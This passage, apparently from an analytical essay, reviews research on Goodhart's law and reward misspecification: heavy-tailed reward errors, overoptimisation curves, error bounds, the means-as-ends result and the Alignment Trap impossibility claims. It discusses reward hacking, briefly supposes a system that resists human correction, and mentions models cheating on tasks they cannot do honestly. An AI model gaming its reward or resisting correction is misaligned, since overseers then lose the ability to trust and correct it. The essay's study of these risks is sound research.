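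Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward has heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. They note that a designer can prevent this by capping the reward. To see whether real rewards have such errors, they examined two small reward models, which score a language model's replies in place of a human rater. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, but larger and newer reward models may differ.

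A cap doesn't prevent every failure. In the earlier example, 1% of plans exploited a fault in the scoring. No plan scored above 2, but a program that compared 1,000 plans still achieved almost no true value.

The theorems show that optimisation backfires under some distributions and helps under others, and nobody knows which of these resembles a real system. They don't support a claim as strong as that of Maier and colleagues, who call the harmful outcome a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI.

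### Finding the breaking point

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often stronger optimisation of a flawed reward lowers the true reward in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They optimised policies for mixtures of the true reward and a second random one, in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. The fall was less severe for agents that gave little weight to future reward, so this is another case where a limited agent does less harm with a flawed reward.

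They also devised a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall but loses 10–44% of the reward on average. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong as a general claim. But any such rule needs some information about how wrong the reward could be, and developers of general-purpose systems may not have information they can trust.

### Errors in behaviour and errors in the goal

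Maier and colleagues begin with every way a model can miss its objective, but they apply Goodhart's law only to estimation error and badly specified objectives, which change what training optimises. Being too small for its task does not by itself make a model an example of the danger they describe.

The distinction matters because a system's own search can amplify an error in its goal, whereas an error in its behaviour need not grow. Suppose a delivery driver takes a wrong turn at 1 junction in 100. The driver's error rate stays at 1% however many routes are available. Now suppose a route planner uses a map that wrongly gives 1 road in 100 a travel time of zero. The planner searches for the fastest route, so it sends many trips along those roads, and a more thorough planner finds more ways to include them.

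Errors in behaviour can still do great harm if a single mistake is severe enough or if mistakes add up over many steps. But they don't get worse just because the system becomes better at pursuing its goal. Limited capacity leads to the planner's kind of error only if it distorts a goal that the model uses to guide a search, and so far there is little evidence that trained models have such goals.

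### What a small error in the goal can cost

Even an error in the goal has a limited effect if it is small everywhere. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the reward an agent pursues differs from the true one by at most ε in every situation. With a discount factor of γ, the total values that the two rewards give to any one policy then differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

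An agent that follows the best policy for the wrong reward may overrate that policy by this amount and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount. It therefore loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

This is a special case of a standard result that Lobel and Parr (2024) state and improve in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of a maximum of 100. Strong optimisation doesn't make every gap disastrous, because the loss is never more than a fraction 2ε of the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), however far ahead the agent looks and however well it optimises.

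Errors in estimates of long-run value are more dangerous than errors in the reward. If an agent picks actions using value estimates that are off by up to ε, its loss can reach 2γε/(1 − γ), a bound that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls pessimistic but finite. With γ = 0.99 and estimates that are off by 1% of the scale, the bound is 198% of the scale, which guarantees nothing because no agent can lose more than 100%.

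The guarantee for rewards also fails if the error is small only on average. Suppose an agent chooses once among 1,000 actions. Its reward is correct for 999 of them, which are each worth 0.9, but is 1 for the last action, which is worth 0. The average error is 0.001, but the agent picks the last action and loses 0.9.

A reward that is accurate on its training data has the same weakness. Karwowski and colleagues point out that optimising it may still produce bad behaviour, because the agent meets situations that differ from those in the data. Developers can measure the average error on a sample but can rarely check every situation, so they seldom know the ε that the guarantee requires.

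### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a result that seems to contradict this bound: a slight error in the goal can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability p at each step. It then reaches the means, where each step costs 1, and can either stay there or go on to the end, which pays M. From the end it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and its average reward per step is

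p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p)

With M = 100 and p = 0.01, this is 0.97.

The value of a state is the reward that the agent can expect from there onwards, measured in the table below relative to the common state. The means has a high value because it leads straight to the end. Suppose the agent pursues a mixture of 97% true reward and 3% value:

| State | True reward | Value | Pursued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
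| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Staying at the means earns 1.9 per step on the pursued reward, while always moving on earns 1.0. The agent therefore stays at the means forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the share of value is, as long as M is large enough and p small enough.

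The two results are consistent. The pursued reward is wrong by at most ε = 2.94 in any state, so the bound, applied to the average reward per step, allows a loss of up to 5.88. The actual loss is 1.97. This is only 2% of the difference between the lowest and highest rewards, but it is the entire difference between the best and worst policies, because no policy can reach the end often. To judge whether a reward error is small enough, an evaluator should therefore compare 2ε with the difference between a good policy and a bad one, rather than with the largest possible reward.

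Marklund and colleagues also explain how such errors arise. People often choose things for what they lead to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them to stay healthy. If people choose this way between single steps, a common method of learning rewards from their choices can learn value instead of reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder it should have used on the way to a key. This behavior supports their explanation, but the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also think their definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings.

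### The complexity-barrier argument

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further than Maier and colleagues, arguing that nobody can make highly capable AI safe through machine learning. Yao assumes that the policy class can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a given set of inputs, and that society tolerates fewer errors as systems become more capable. Yao counts a policy as safe only if it causes no harm on any input.

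Yao's soundest theorem shows that verifying that a policy is perfectly safe is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every input. For any such formula, one can build a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true, so the policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding this is *coNP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

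However, the proof covers only error tolerances below 2^(−m), which is less than one failure among all possible inputs. Yao expects society to demand at most one error in a billion, and that tolerance is below 2^(−m) only if m is 29 or less. Such a policy has at most about 540 million possible inputs, which a computer could test one by one.

An evaluator who tests three billion random inputs without a failure can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion. A low error rate would not protect against someone who deliberately looks for the failures, which is one reason Yao insists on worst-case guarantees. But even if verifying policies is hard in the worst case, particular policies can be easy to verify, such as one that can take only actions from a short approved list.

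Yao also claims that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume, so training would almost never find one. But the proof assumes that a network's margin of safety changes continuously with its parameters. This means a network with some margin to spare stays safe after any small enough change, so the safe settings have positive volume. Yao's simulation also fits poorly with the claim, since 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies met a 1% limit on the probability of a hazard without training.

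Another theorem puts the safe fraction of policies at 2^(−2^m), but it assumes that only one function is safe. When m = 4, there are 16 inputs and 65,536 possible functions. If a wrong answer is dangerous on only one of those inputs, half of the functions are safe.

Yao claims that safe conduct requires more arbitrary rules than any feasible network can store. If this is true, some approximation error in safety itself would be unavoidable. Yao only sketches a proof and does not estimate how much information the rules contain or how much a network can hold.

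### Whether optimisation needs a limit

The best case for a limit doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem. Developers can't check a learned goal in every situation a capable agent might bring about, and the three-state example shows that a slight error can ruin the result. Engineers usually learn from failures and correct them, but a system that resists correction could prevent this. Even a modest probability of permanent loss could justify giving up some performance.

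The strongest objection is that unavoidable error adds very little to this reasoning. The disaster that Maier and colleagues describe happens only if a system uses a goal to guide its search, the goal is badly wrong where the search leads, and people fail to notice or correct the result in time. Each condition needs its own evidence. Being unable to tell a harmful gap from a harmless one in advance shows only that harm is possible. People can also judge a system's highest-scoring behaviour directly, even if they can't write their standards down as a formula. Such checks are useful but can miss sudden changes, like those that Pan and colleagues saw when networks passed a certain size.

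On balance, the argument supports caution about optimising a learned reward far beyond the conditions in which it was tested, but it doesn't establish that every general-purpose system will become dangerous if developers keep optimising it.

A limit would also be hard to set. If nobody can locate the breaking point, we can't tell whether a given limit is below it, although a lower limit could still reduce the risk. Maier and colleagues suggest two limits, stopping early and restricting the policy class. Both give up some performance on the specified objective, but restricting the policy class also leaves more tasks that the model can't do honestly, which can make cheating more likely.
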